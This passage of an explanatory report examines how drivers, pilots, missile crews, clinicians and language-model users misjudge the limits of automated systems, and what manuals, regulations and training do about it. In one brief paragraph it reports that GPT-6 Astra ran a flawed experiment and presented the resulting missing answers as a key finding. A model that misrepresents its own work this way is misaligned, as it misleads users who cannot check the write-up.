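Remote driving also involves delay. Operators see the road as it was a moment ago, and their commands take time to reach the car. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, a car at 30 km/h moves 2.5 m before it responds, and a car at 100 km/h moves 8.3 m, in addition to the distance it covers while the operator reacts.

If the connection fails altogether, the car has to reach safety without the operator, for example by braking to a stop in the lane or pulling onto the shoulder. Engineers call this a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. Brettin and colleagues base the ODD for remote operation on a vehicle's ability to perform this manoeuvre. The remote link therefore has its own ODD, which can be narrower than what the operator could manage with a perfect connection.

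A calculation shows why the road surface matters even for a remote driver with excellent video. Suppose a car takes half a second to detect that it has lost the connection and then brakes to a stop. With the friction values that Vassilev and colleagues used for dry and wet asphalt, it needs the following distances:

| Speed | Dry asphalt | Wet asphalt |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 19 m |
| 100 km/h | 67 m | 174 m |

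A company might reasonably allow remote driving at 30 km/h on a quiet street, where a stopped car is mostly a nuisance. On a freeway, remote driving could leave the car stopped in fast traffic. The company would also have to check mobile coverage along the route, since trees can weaken the signal.

Assistance can work over a much weaker connection because the software is still driving, but it requires enough staff. In an invented example, each of 1,000 cars requests help once every 10 hours, and each request takes a minute. On average, fewer than two assistants are busy. If a storm makes each car request help every half hour and each request takes two minutes, 67 are busy. A company staffed for an ordinary day would leave most of its cars waiting during the storm, when they most need help. The fleet's ODD therefore also depends on staffing.

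Even if a company has enough remote staff, a car that mistakes a construction zone for open road won't alert them. The company could detect the mistake by monitoring information that doesn't depend on the car's perception, such as whether its location is inside a known closure. California's new rules also include standards for remote operations staff.

### What the crash statistics cover

Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside organization, puts the reduction at 68%, but its figure also includes less serious crashes. Together, the two figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the roads where the cars usually drive, but the institute's figure excludes freeways and combines cities with very different results.

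Entries into closed lanes barely affect such figures, because they caused no reported crashes. They also look rare compared with all of Waymo's driving. Walford cites more than half a million trips a week, or about 2.9 million between 1 October and 9 November. Eleven entries in that time is about one per 260,000 trips.

However, most of those trips never came near a closed freeway lane. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of them used a freeway and 1% of those freeway trips met a closure. The cars would then have met about 1,430 closures and entered one in every 130. If only 0.1% of freeway trips met a closure, they would have entered one in 13. A regulator needs to know the actual rate, and only Waymo has the data to calculate it. Any overall error rate combines results from different conditions, and this is an extreme case.

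A company that keeps its fleet out of bad conditions also learns little about how the fleet would perform in them. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 6 in storms, and do 5% of their driving in storms, so their overall rate is 2.2. If the fleet stays parked in storms and has 1 crash per million miles, the company can report 55% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers overall, or 50% fewer than human drivers in the same weather.

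That distortion is small, and the missing storm rate matters more. If the fleet began to do 5% of its driving in storms, it could have 25 crashes per million miles there, about four times the human rate, and still have an overall crash rate no higher than people's.

The same applies to autumn in a city with more trees. Much of Waymo's record comes from Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Austin, where snow is rare and few streets spend weeks under wet leaves. A company moving to Boston could measure ordinary lane-keeping errors on leaves in five days. Estimating a rate of one error per 100 km takes 9,600 km of driving, which twenty cars with trained specialists at the wheel could cover in that time if each drove 100 km of leaf-covered road a day. Crashes are too rare to measure this way, so the company would have to open those streets to driverless cars without knowing the crash rate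 on leaves, or keep the cars off them until the leaves were gone.

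## Evidence from medicine, aviation, air defence and language models

Drivers can see leaves on a road, but the conditions that degrade automated systems in other fields may be less visible. They include the hospital where a system runs, the mode its software has switched to, the kind of attack it faces, and the task a user gives it. Operators in these fields also differ from drivers in their training and in how much time they have to act.

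### A sepsis alarm at a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors try to treat it early with antibiotics. Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software for many US hospitals, supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an *AUC* of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

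Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the results were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

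The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about one in every 38 patients it flagged.

The score missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and ward staff would struggle to discover this themselves. They soon recognise a false alert, but a missed case produces no alert, and a doctor who spots the sepsis unaided has no reason to look up the score.

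The share of correct alerts also depends on how common sepsis is among a hospital's patients, even if the model detects it equally well everywhere. With Michigan's detection and false-alarm rates, only about 4% of alerts would be correct at a hospital where 2% of patients had sepsis instead of 7%.

The model's accuracy also changes during a patient's stay. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it again at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When the model used only data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 62% of the time. This fell to 53% when it used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected an infection, so it was least helpful when they didn't suspect one.

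These results apply to an earlier version of the model. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. But a hospital still can't tell from a supplier's figures how a model will perform on its own wards.

Many US hospitals don't report checking their predictive models for accuracy or bias. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals said they used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated bias. Hospitals were more likely to have evaluated their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or had built their own models. Hospitals answered the survey as institutions, so one could count as having evaluated a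 model even if none of its doctors or nurses saw the result.

Hospital size could explain some of this pattern. A hospital needs about 340 sepsis cases to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, the share that a model catches. At Michigan's sepsis rate, that means roughly 5,000 stays. Michigan had that many in about six weeks. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year would need two and a half years, and by then the supplier may have changed the model.

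### Pilots and the changing flight mode

Commercial pilots get far more training than drivers, and they usually fly one type of aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University report, compares how the two main manufacturers divide authority between pilot and software.

Each aircraft has a *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and other conditions that its maker considers safe. Airbus uses "hard" limits, so the software rejects commands that would take the aircraft outside the envelope. Boeing uses "soft" limits, which warn the pilot but let the pilot override them. Airbus pilots therefore have to know when the protection is available, while Boeing pilots have to know when to heed a warning.

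On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, crashed into the Atlantic after ice made its speed readings inconsistent and the autopilot shut off. According to the French investigators' final report, the loss of reliable speed data also switched the flight controls to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, when the wings lose lift. The crew raised the nose and the aircraft stalled.

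A pilot who believes that an Airbus won't stall is very nearly right in normal flight. That belief became dangerous within seconds because the mode had changed, much as a driver's well-founded trust becomes dangerous when leaves cover the lane lines.

The aircraft did give warnings, including a stall alarm, but Kahn and colleagues write that the flurry of alerts made it extremely hard for the crew to understand what was happening. The stall alarm was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the software to treat the data as valid, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The crew had just over four minutes between the loss of the autopilot and the impact.

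Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX without properly explaining it to pilots. MCAS could push the nose down to prevent a stall. Two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people after it activated when it shouldn't have. Pilots could override it, but Kahn and colleagues argue that the poor communication may have broken Boeing's own principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience. The NTSB found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed when it rated the hazard.

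Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither philosophy is inherently better, and that each works when the maker applies and explains it consistently. Three accidents are no basis for ranking the two, since both companies' aircraft are very safe. But the accidents are evidence that training alone doesn't solve the problem. Training gave these pilots an accurate mental model of the aircraft in one mode or software version, and the aircraft then behaved as it would in another.

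The French accident also raised the worry that pilots' skills may fade because automation handles so much routine flying that they rarely have to take control in difficult conditions. Drivers who use automated steering every day could lose their skills in the same way, without the simulator sessions that airlines use to counter the loss.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. Both have similar modes, including manual identification, in which a person decides whether a radar track is friendly or hostile. In a second mode, the software identifies the track and a person decides whether to fire. In a third, the software identifies the track and fires unless somebody stops it.

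The Army and the Navy used similar machines differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, because a crew has very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, even when the software could do it, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning.

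During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misclassified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the friendly-fire incidents that year, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken engagement. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, which the Army had encouraged through guidance, training that stressed "rote drills", and confidence left over from the Patriot's reputation in the 1991 Gulf War.

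That reputation came from a different mission. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a battery's software recognises 95% of enemy missiles and mistakes one friendly flight in 100,000 for a missile. In a campaign with 500 missiles and a million friendly flights past the radar, it would raise 475 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so a crew that fired at every alarm would be right about 98% of the time. With 10 missiles and the same number of friendly flights, it would raise an average of 9.5 correct alarms and 10 false ones. The software's error rates would be the same, but just over half of its alarms would now be for friendly aircraft. A crew that had learned to trust it in the first campaign could not tell this from the display.

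Despite the Navy's caution, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. According to an analysis that Kahn and colleagues cite, the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had intelligence suggesting an attack that weekend. Since the software was right, more scepticism about it would not have helped them.

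The comparison between the Army and the Navy supports the claim that an organisation's rules affect how its operators use similar technology. It is weaker evidence about which rules are safer, because the two services faced different threats in different wars, and there were too few shootdowns to estimate reliably how often either approach prevents them.

### Whether the Patriot's users were the problem

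*Machine Failing*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, puts more of the blame for accidents on how the military buys software. It theorizes that accidents become more likely under a *waterfall* process, in which contractors settle the requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence. Soldiers usually try the system only near the end, when major changes cost too much.

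This can cause accidents in three ways. Contractors may produce confusing displays, they may not learn how soldiers will really use the system, and the military may accept hazards found in testing because it is too late to redesign anything. The article quotes the Army psychologist John Hawley on an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect "could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

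The best evidence for this view comes from Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile in 1991. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 US soldiers. The cause was a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran.

The US General Accounting Office's report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explained the error. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but a tenth has no exact binary form. The software cut it off after 24 bits, so each tenth was short by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the clock was off by about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place.

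Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a fix. *Machine Failing* reports that they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. About five days before the attack, the Patriot project office warned users that "very long run times" could cause a problem but, according to the General Accounting Office, didn't say how long. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

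Restarting the computer would have cleared the error, so the crew could have avoided the failure if they had known how many hours of running were too many. The warning mentioned long running times but gave no number, much as a car manual may warn about "covered markings" without saying how much covering is too much. The crew can hardly have shown automation bias here, since nothing on their screens contradicted the system.

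The 2003 shootdowns are harder to attribute to one cause. *Machine Failing* treats decisions by procurement officials and contractors as central, but accepts that human error played a part. Kahn and colleagues place more blame on the users' organisation, although the Defense Science Board review they cite also found fault with the Patriot's displays and software. The two accounts are compatible if poor displays make blind trust more likely and are more dangerous when operators have been trained by rote.

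They do recommend different repairs. If poor training was the main cause, the Army could have prevented the deaths by training crews better on the existing equipment. If the software was the main cause, better-trained crews would still have faced misleading information with seconds to decide. The case for involving users early seems strong either way, because doing so would reveal both kinds of problem. But the claim in *Machine Failing* that early design accounts for 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions comes from a single study of military aviation accidents, and a safety-relevant decision isn't necessarily the cause of an accident.

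### What one good answer suggests about the next

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, does thousands of tasks through the same text box, and users have to guess which tasks it does well. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that guess. They asked survey participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, with questions from 79 tasks.

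For most random pairs of questions, seeing a language model's answer to the first didn't change how well people expected it to answer the second. When it did, people tended to reason as they might about a person. They doubted the model's knowledge of chemistry if it got an easy question about colours wrong, but a right answer to that question did little to change their expectations.

People who can do advanced work can nearly always do the basics, so it is sensible to infer one from the other when judging a person. The same inference can fail for language models. One model in the study, Llama-2, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at simple arithmetic. It also kept track of which footballer was playing where in one puzzle, but not in another with almost the same wording.

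A more capable model can get a larger share of its users' questions wrong. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who gives the first model 100 arithmetic questions gets 100 right answers. If the same user sees the second model do harder maths and gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, a third of the answers will be wrong.

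To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched eight models' answers. For each question, the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the probability that people give to a correct answer, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. They then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. To get b for new questions, they used a small language model trained on the survey responses.

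When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

A difference of about 0.01, from 500 sampled pairs of questions, is weak evidence for that conclusion. The scores themselves are more striking, because all eight models scored near 0.38. The score gives so much weight to wrong answers that it is almost entirely the average doubt people had about questions the model got wrong. A score near 0.38 therefore means that, on average, people gave the model a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed.

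People may misjudge automated systems partly because they are used to predicting other people. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices of other humans much more accurately than those of generative AI. They projected their own preferences onto both to a similar degree, which works better for predicting humans.

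### Experience with one task carried to another

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the particular mistakes in that study are out of date. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) avoided this problem in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* by scripting the AI's answers. They had 240 people use one simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after each of the ten trials in a task and then estimated the assistant's accuracy.

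For every 10 percentage points higher people's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the picture task with an estimate of 85% instead of 45% would therefore begin the grammar task with an estimate 12 to 16 points higher, even though the assistant was about to get most answers wrong.

They were also slow to correct themselves. In the Bayesian benchmark that the team used, the change in belief after an answer is

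(outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

where the outcome is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n measures how firmly the person held the original belief. If somebody starts at 70% with n = 9, one wrong answer should lower their estimate by 7 points. On average, participants moved only about half as far as this rule prescribes.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict. A system that does well at one task often does well at others, and participants had no way of knowing that these three accuracy levels were unrelated, so some carry-over is reasonable. It does harm when users update slowly, because they may finish the new task before correcting their estimate.

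People may care less than expected about which tasks a model fails. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and made one, three or five errors. Some participants saw errors on the simplest diagrams, others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and win $0.50 if it succeeded.

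The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The average was $0.23 when the errors were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to discourage people more than errors on hard ones.

The bids also differed by less than the error rates justified. A tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth $0.45 a try, and one that succeeds half the time is worth $0.25, so the bids of someone who only wants to maximise winnings should differ by about $0.20. The actual difference was $0.06, perhaps partly because participants had to write the instructions themselves and doubted that they could. An average bid also can't show whether people learned to use the tool for complex diagrams and avoid it for simple ones, which would have earned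 them the most.

Labels also affect expectations. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people worked with GPT and Claude models, but the name and capability scores on the screen didn't always belong to the model that was answering. Their ratings reflected the expectations set by these labels more than the model's performance.

Users who avoid tasks they think are beyond a model have the opposite problem, because they never find out when a newer model can do them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls this an "abstention trap". Drivers who switch off automated steering on every wooded road after one failure would likewise not notice if an update fixed the problem.

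The same paper argues that overall benchmark scores understate risk. In its model, reliability varies because a system's knowledge has gaps of different widths, and more tasks fall into a wide gap than a narrow one. If two gaps are 1 and 9 units wide (again, invented figures), their average width is 5. But a task that falls at random into one of them will be in the wide gap nine times out of ten, so the average width that users encounter is 8.2.

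### Two models with the same score

A single score can mislead an organisation choosing between models. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of an index that Epoch AI, a research group, compiles from many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. On average, Fable 5.2 met 82% of the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, while GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. None of the six models fully met the standard.

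A month earlier, the two companies' previous models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had both scored 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). An employer who learned in October that the companies' models were equally good at this work, and still believed it in mid-November, would have been wrong.

The 17-point gap shouldn't carry too much weight. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round had only 11 tasks. If the November round was similar, a few tasks could account for much of the gap. The order might also reverse on another employer's work. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) shows that an index can hide such reversals. In the earlier pair, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167.

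Benchmarks also leave out parts of a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that even benchmarks built from paid work use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks. In Epoch's October test, models did better at such tasks than at open-ended ones that needed judgement.

In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A reader who didn't know how to run such an experiment would have seen no sign of the problem in the finished write-up.

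The limits of language models are probably becoming harder for users to learn, even as the models fail less. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the unevenness of the models' abilities "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe. Warning staff that a model sometimes misjudges which of its results matter is much harder than warning them that it invents references.

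### Time, training and the cost of checking

In all these fields, a good record in one set of conditions led people to expect too much in another. The Patriot's reputation from 1991 had much the same effect on its crews as half an hour of smooth driving had on Volvo's test drivers. Operators have very different means of correcting that expectation, however:

| Operator | Time to act | Required training | How errors show themselves |
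|---|---|---|---|
| Driver using partial automation | Seconds | None beyond a driving licence | The car drifts or fails to brake |
| Airline pilot | Seconds to minutes | Extensive, for each aircraft type | Instruments and alarms, which may conflict |
| Patriot crew | Seconds to minutes | Military training on the system | Often only after firing |
| Clinician with a sepsis model | Often hours | Varies by hospital | False alerts are visible, missed cases are not |
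| Language-model user | Usually as long as they like | None | Only if the user checks |

Drivers have very little time to react and very little training. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers may learn about a new capability from written notes accompanying a software update, with no exam afterwards. Pilots and missile crews are the better guide to what training could achieve for drivers, and their accidents suggest that training fails when it covers only the system's usual mode or the conditions of the previous war.

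More time helps only if the operator suspects a problem. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had minutes to respond but didn't recognise the stall. A language-model user has plenty of time to check an answer, but has to decide whether checking is worth the effort.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and the user must redo it all if the model gets it wrong. If checking the model's work takes 20 minutes, using the model saves time on average when it succeeds more than a third of the time. If checking takes 50 minutes, it must succeed more than five times in six. A user who can check quickly therefore needs only a rough idea of the model's limits. A driver can't undo a drift across the centre line, so having only a rough idea of a driving system's limits is far more dangerous.

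Language-model users can also practise safely. Someone who asks a model ten questions of one kind, with known answers, and sees no errors can rule out only error rates above about 26%. But they can ask a hundred in an afternoon, whereas a driver may wait a year for the next leaf-covered road. If the model makes no errors on the hundred, the limit falls to about 3%.

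## Telling operators about limits: manuals, training and warnings

Drivers can't safely learn the rare limits of automated steering by testing it on many leaf-covered roads, so most of what they know about those limits has to come from the carmaker. The carmaker can explain the limits in a manual or a training course, or show them on a display during the drive. It can also prevent the software from running beyond those limits, which takes the decision away from the driver.

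### What Tesla's manual lists

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the Model S owner's manual, gives ten examples of situations in which the driver may need to intervene, including construction zones, debris in the road, very curved roads, and narrow roads with oncoming cars. Tesla says that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can also significantly degrade performance. A second page, Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, mentions faded lane markings and tells drivers not to use cruise control on icy or slippery roads.

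Neither page mentions leaves or covered lane lines. A careful reader could work out the problem, since leaves make paint hard to see, as wear does, wet leaves are slippery, and a pile of leaves might count as debris. But the reader would have to combine entries from both pages before reaching the bend.

Tesla states that both lists are incomplete. It says the examples for Full Self-Driving (FSD) are "only a fraction of the possible scenarios" that can cause unexpected behaviour, and that the car "can suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal and straight-forward". Admitting the gaps is honest, and safer than presenting a list that looks complete, because drivers might assume that anything missing from such a list was safe. But Tesla also makes drivers responsible for learning FSD's limitations and the situations in which it may not work as expected, so they have to discover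 the unlisted ones on the road.

People would have to be able to stay ready to take over for hours, and being ready would have to be enough, for Tesla to argue convincingly that drivers don't need to know where the car will fail. One entry in the cruise-control list describes almost exactly what happened on Volvo's test track, where the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed a stationary object. Those drivers had been told about the car's limitations, but 28% still hit the object.

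A long list is also hard to use. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the listed conditions cover half the distance a driver travels in a year and account for eight of the car's ten errors. A driver who switches the system off in all of them avoids eight errors but gives up half of its use. If two of those conditions, hidden lane lines and construction zones, make up 2% of the distance and cause four of the errors, a list of just those two would let the driver avoid four errors while giving up only 2% of the system's use. Many drivers would benefit more from the shorter list, although the longer one protects the company better in court.

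The most useful manual entry would explain how the system works, how bad a condition can get before drivers should take over, and whether to expect a warning. For example, it could explain that the cameras follow painted lines, that drivers should steer for themselves whenever they can't see those lines, and that the car may give no alert. Drivers could then apply the entry to lines hidden by leaves, even if it didn't mention leaves. The point at which drivers should take over may change with each software update, but a carmaker can update an online manual at the same time.

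### What the law requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the terms on which participating countries approve cars with partial automation. (UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe. The United States approves cars under a different system.) Besides the owner's manual, the carmaker has to provide free information that people without technical knowledge can understand. It must cover, among other things:

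- the system's capabilities and limitations
- its *system boundaries*, meaning the conditions within which the maker designed it to assist, and those that impair it
- what the car does when it reaches or exceeds a boundary
- the driver's responsibilities, how to override the system, and what its messages mean

The carmaker must not mislead customers about any of this. The regulation's guidance includes road surface, grip, weather and the availability of lane markings among the possible boundaries, so a carmaker that knows covered lane markings limit its system has an obvious place to declare it.

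Some of the most useful information goes only to the approval authority. The maker has to tell the authority what the software uses besides painted lines to find the lane, such as road edges, kerbs or parked cars, and whether the car will keep steering in each case. A driver who knew this could predict fairly well what the car would do on a road covered in leaves. The regulation doesn't specifically require makers to give drivers this information, although publishing it would cost very little.

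UNECE concedes that neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the materials. The terms described here are from the original text and may change. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists an April 2026 proposal to amend several parts of the regulation, including the paragraphs on system boundaries.

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers many more kinds of system. Article 13 requires makers of high-risk AI to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and limitations, and describe any "known or foreseeable" circumstance in which using it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. These instructions go to the deployer, usually the organization using the system, such as a hospital or an employer. Article 14 requires makers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations,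 stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the law postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain both articles. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as employment and critical infrastructure. For AI safety components in products with their own EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

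Even then, Articles 13 and 14 won't apply directly to cars, including their automated steering. Vehicles remain under their own legislation, and the European Commission is to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The 2026 amendments put machinery under a similar arrangement, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. By contrast, a sepsis model sold in the EU as a medical device would probably have to meet both articles from August 2028.

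### Limits that nobody has found

A carmaker can't describe a limit that it hasn't discovered. Regulation 171 requires makers to document any declared boundary that the system can't detect, and to justify why this doesn't make the system unsafe, but it doesn't cover boundaries that they never declared. The word "foreseeable" in the AI Act covers more, because fallen leaves are foreseeable in a country with deciduous trees even if no engineer has tested the system on them. An unusual combination, such as wet leaves under low sun beside old roadworks markings, might be neither known nor foreseeable.

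Makers can't list every condition they haven't tested, but they could still disclose the ones they have. Suppose a company published that its cars had driven 300 km on leaf-covered roads by day without an error, and had not been tested on them at night. By the rule of three, the daytime error rate is probably below one per 100 km, while the night-time rate is unknown. Few drivers would do that calculation, but "not tested at night" is easy to understand, and a company buying cars for a fleet could use the distances.

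Approval tests are unlikely to reveal many unknown limits. The authority runs them in conditions that allow the system to switch on, and a car passes a basic track test if it succeeds in two runs, with a third allowed if one of the first two fails. If the car succeeds in a share p of runs, its chance of passing is

p² + 2p²(1 − p)

A car that fails 30% of runs would therefore pass the test 78% of the time. The authority can demand more runs, and the maker must also document a success rate of at least 90%, so a lot depends on the quality of the maker's evidence.

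Once the cars are on sale, Regulation 171 requires makers to notify the authority of crashes that set off an airbag or leave someone needing medical assistance, if the system was on at any time in the preceding five seconds. Makers also have to report each year how often their systems switched themselves off after exceeding a boundary, but this covers only boundaries that the systems detected. Neither report would include a silent failure that hurt nobody, such as a car drifting over the centre line of an empty, leafy road.

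### What drivers learn and forget

Training can quickly improve drivers' knowledge, at least of the common cases. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025), in *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers’ First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems*, studied 29 people who had never used conditional automation (SAE Level 3). They filled in a questionnaire about Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot before they knew anything about it, again after a short instructional video, and again after driving with it on a German motorway.

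At the start, the drivers were mostly right about the core functions but misunderstood or didn't know about many of the limits. The video made their mental models more accurate and more complete, even for some limits it didn't explicitly cover. The drive further improved accuracy but made the models less complete, especially for limits the drivers hadn't encountered on the road.

A driver's accuracy can rise even as they forget things. In an invented example with 20 facts to know, a driver has an opinion on 18 after the video and is right about 14 of them, or 78%. After the drive, the driver has an opinion on only 15 and is right about 13, or 87%. The driver now knows one fact fewer, and the missing fact could be the one about leaves.

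The study had no comparison group that watched the video and then waited without driving, so it can't show whether driving made people forget the rarer limits or they would have forgotten them anyway. Answering the same questions three times may also have improved their answers. But Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth's result agrees with Beggiato's road study of adaptive cruise control, in which limits that never occurred dropped out of drivers' mental models over two months. Both studies were small, but they found the same pattern with different systems on real roads, which makes it fairly believable.

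The timing of instruction matters as well as its content. Beggiato's dissertation found that drivers did most of their learning the first time they used the system, which makes the first drive a good time to teach the basics. Feinauer's doctoral thesis on driver education tested a tutorial that people followed during their first drive with an automated vehicle. In a study of 32 people, learning during the drive could be as efficient as learning beforehand, and it also improved how drivers interacted with the automation. In another of Feinauer's studies, adding game elements to the instruction improved people's motivation, their mental models and how they relied on the system.

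None of this would help much with a limit that first appears eight months later. Suppose the chance that a driver remembers a warning about leaves covering lane lines halves every three months (again, an invented rate). Then 16% of drivers who hear it in March will remember it in November, compared with 79% of those who hear it in October. Cars already have the date and their location, so a carmaker could show a short message about covered lane lines the first time a driver switches on the automated steering each autumn. The message would have to be rare, since drivers would soon dismiss one that appeared on every trip.

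Training can also focus on the decision to switch the system on, which drivers make under less time pressure than a takeover. Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023) describe an online video course on when a driver may activate an automated vehicle. They are concerned that drivers with a poor mental model may trust the automation too much and turn it on in unsuitable road conditions. For example, if leaves on a wooded road would cause problems for the system, a driver who makes the right decision at the start of the road does not have to react in three seconds halfway along it.

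### Displays that reveal a missed hazard

A display can help even when the driver has forgotten the manual. In the simulator experiment by Wang and colleagues, windscreen displays showed coloured boxes around detected objects, a green line for the car's planned path over the next three to five seconds, or both. When the car failed to detect a hazard, the hazard had no box around it or the green line ran through it.

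Drivers rated their own awareness about 0.6 points higher with the boxes alone than with no display, and about 0.45 points higher than with the boxes and green line together, which suggests that adding the line cluttered the view. These ratings ranged from 2.3 to 7. The green line alone raised trust ratings, which ranged from 0 to 91, by about 16 points, and both displays together raised them by about 21.

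The increase in trust is worrying because the car had failed in every event that the drivers rated. They may partly have been trusting the display, which gave them accurate evidence of the failure. But a carmaker that judged displays by how much customers trusted the car could easily choose the wrong one.

The evidence that the displays improved takeovers is only indirect. Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the recorded events, and the type of display had no statistically significant direct effect on success. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect, in which displays raised awareness and greater awareness went with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, so those who had just avoided a pedestrian may have rated themselves more aware because they had succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such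 ratings.

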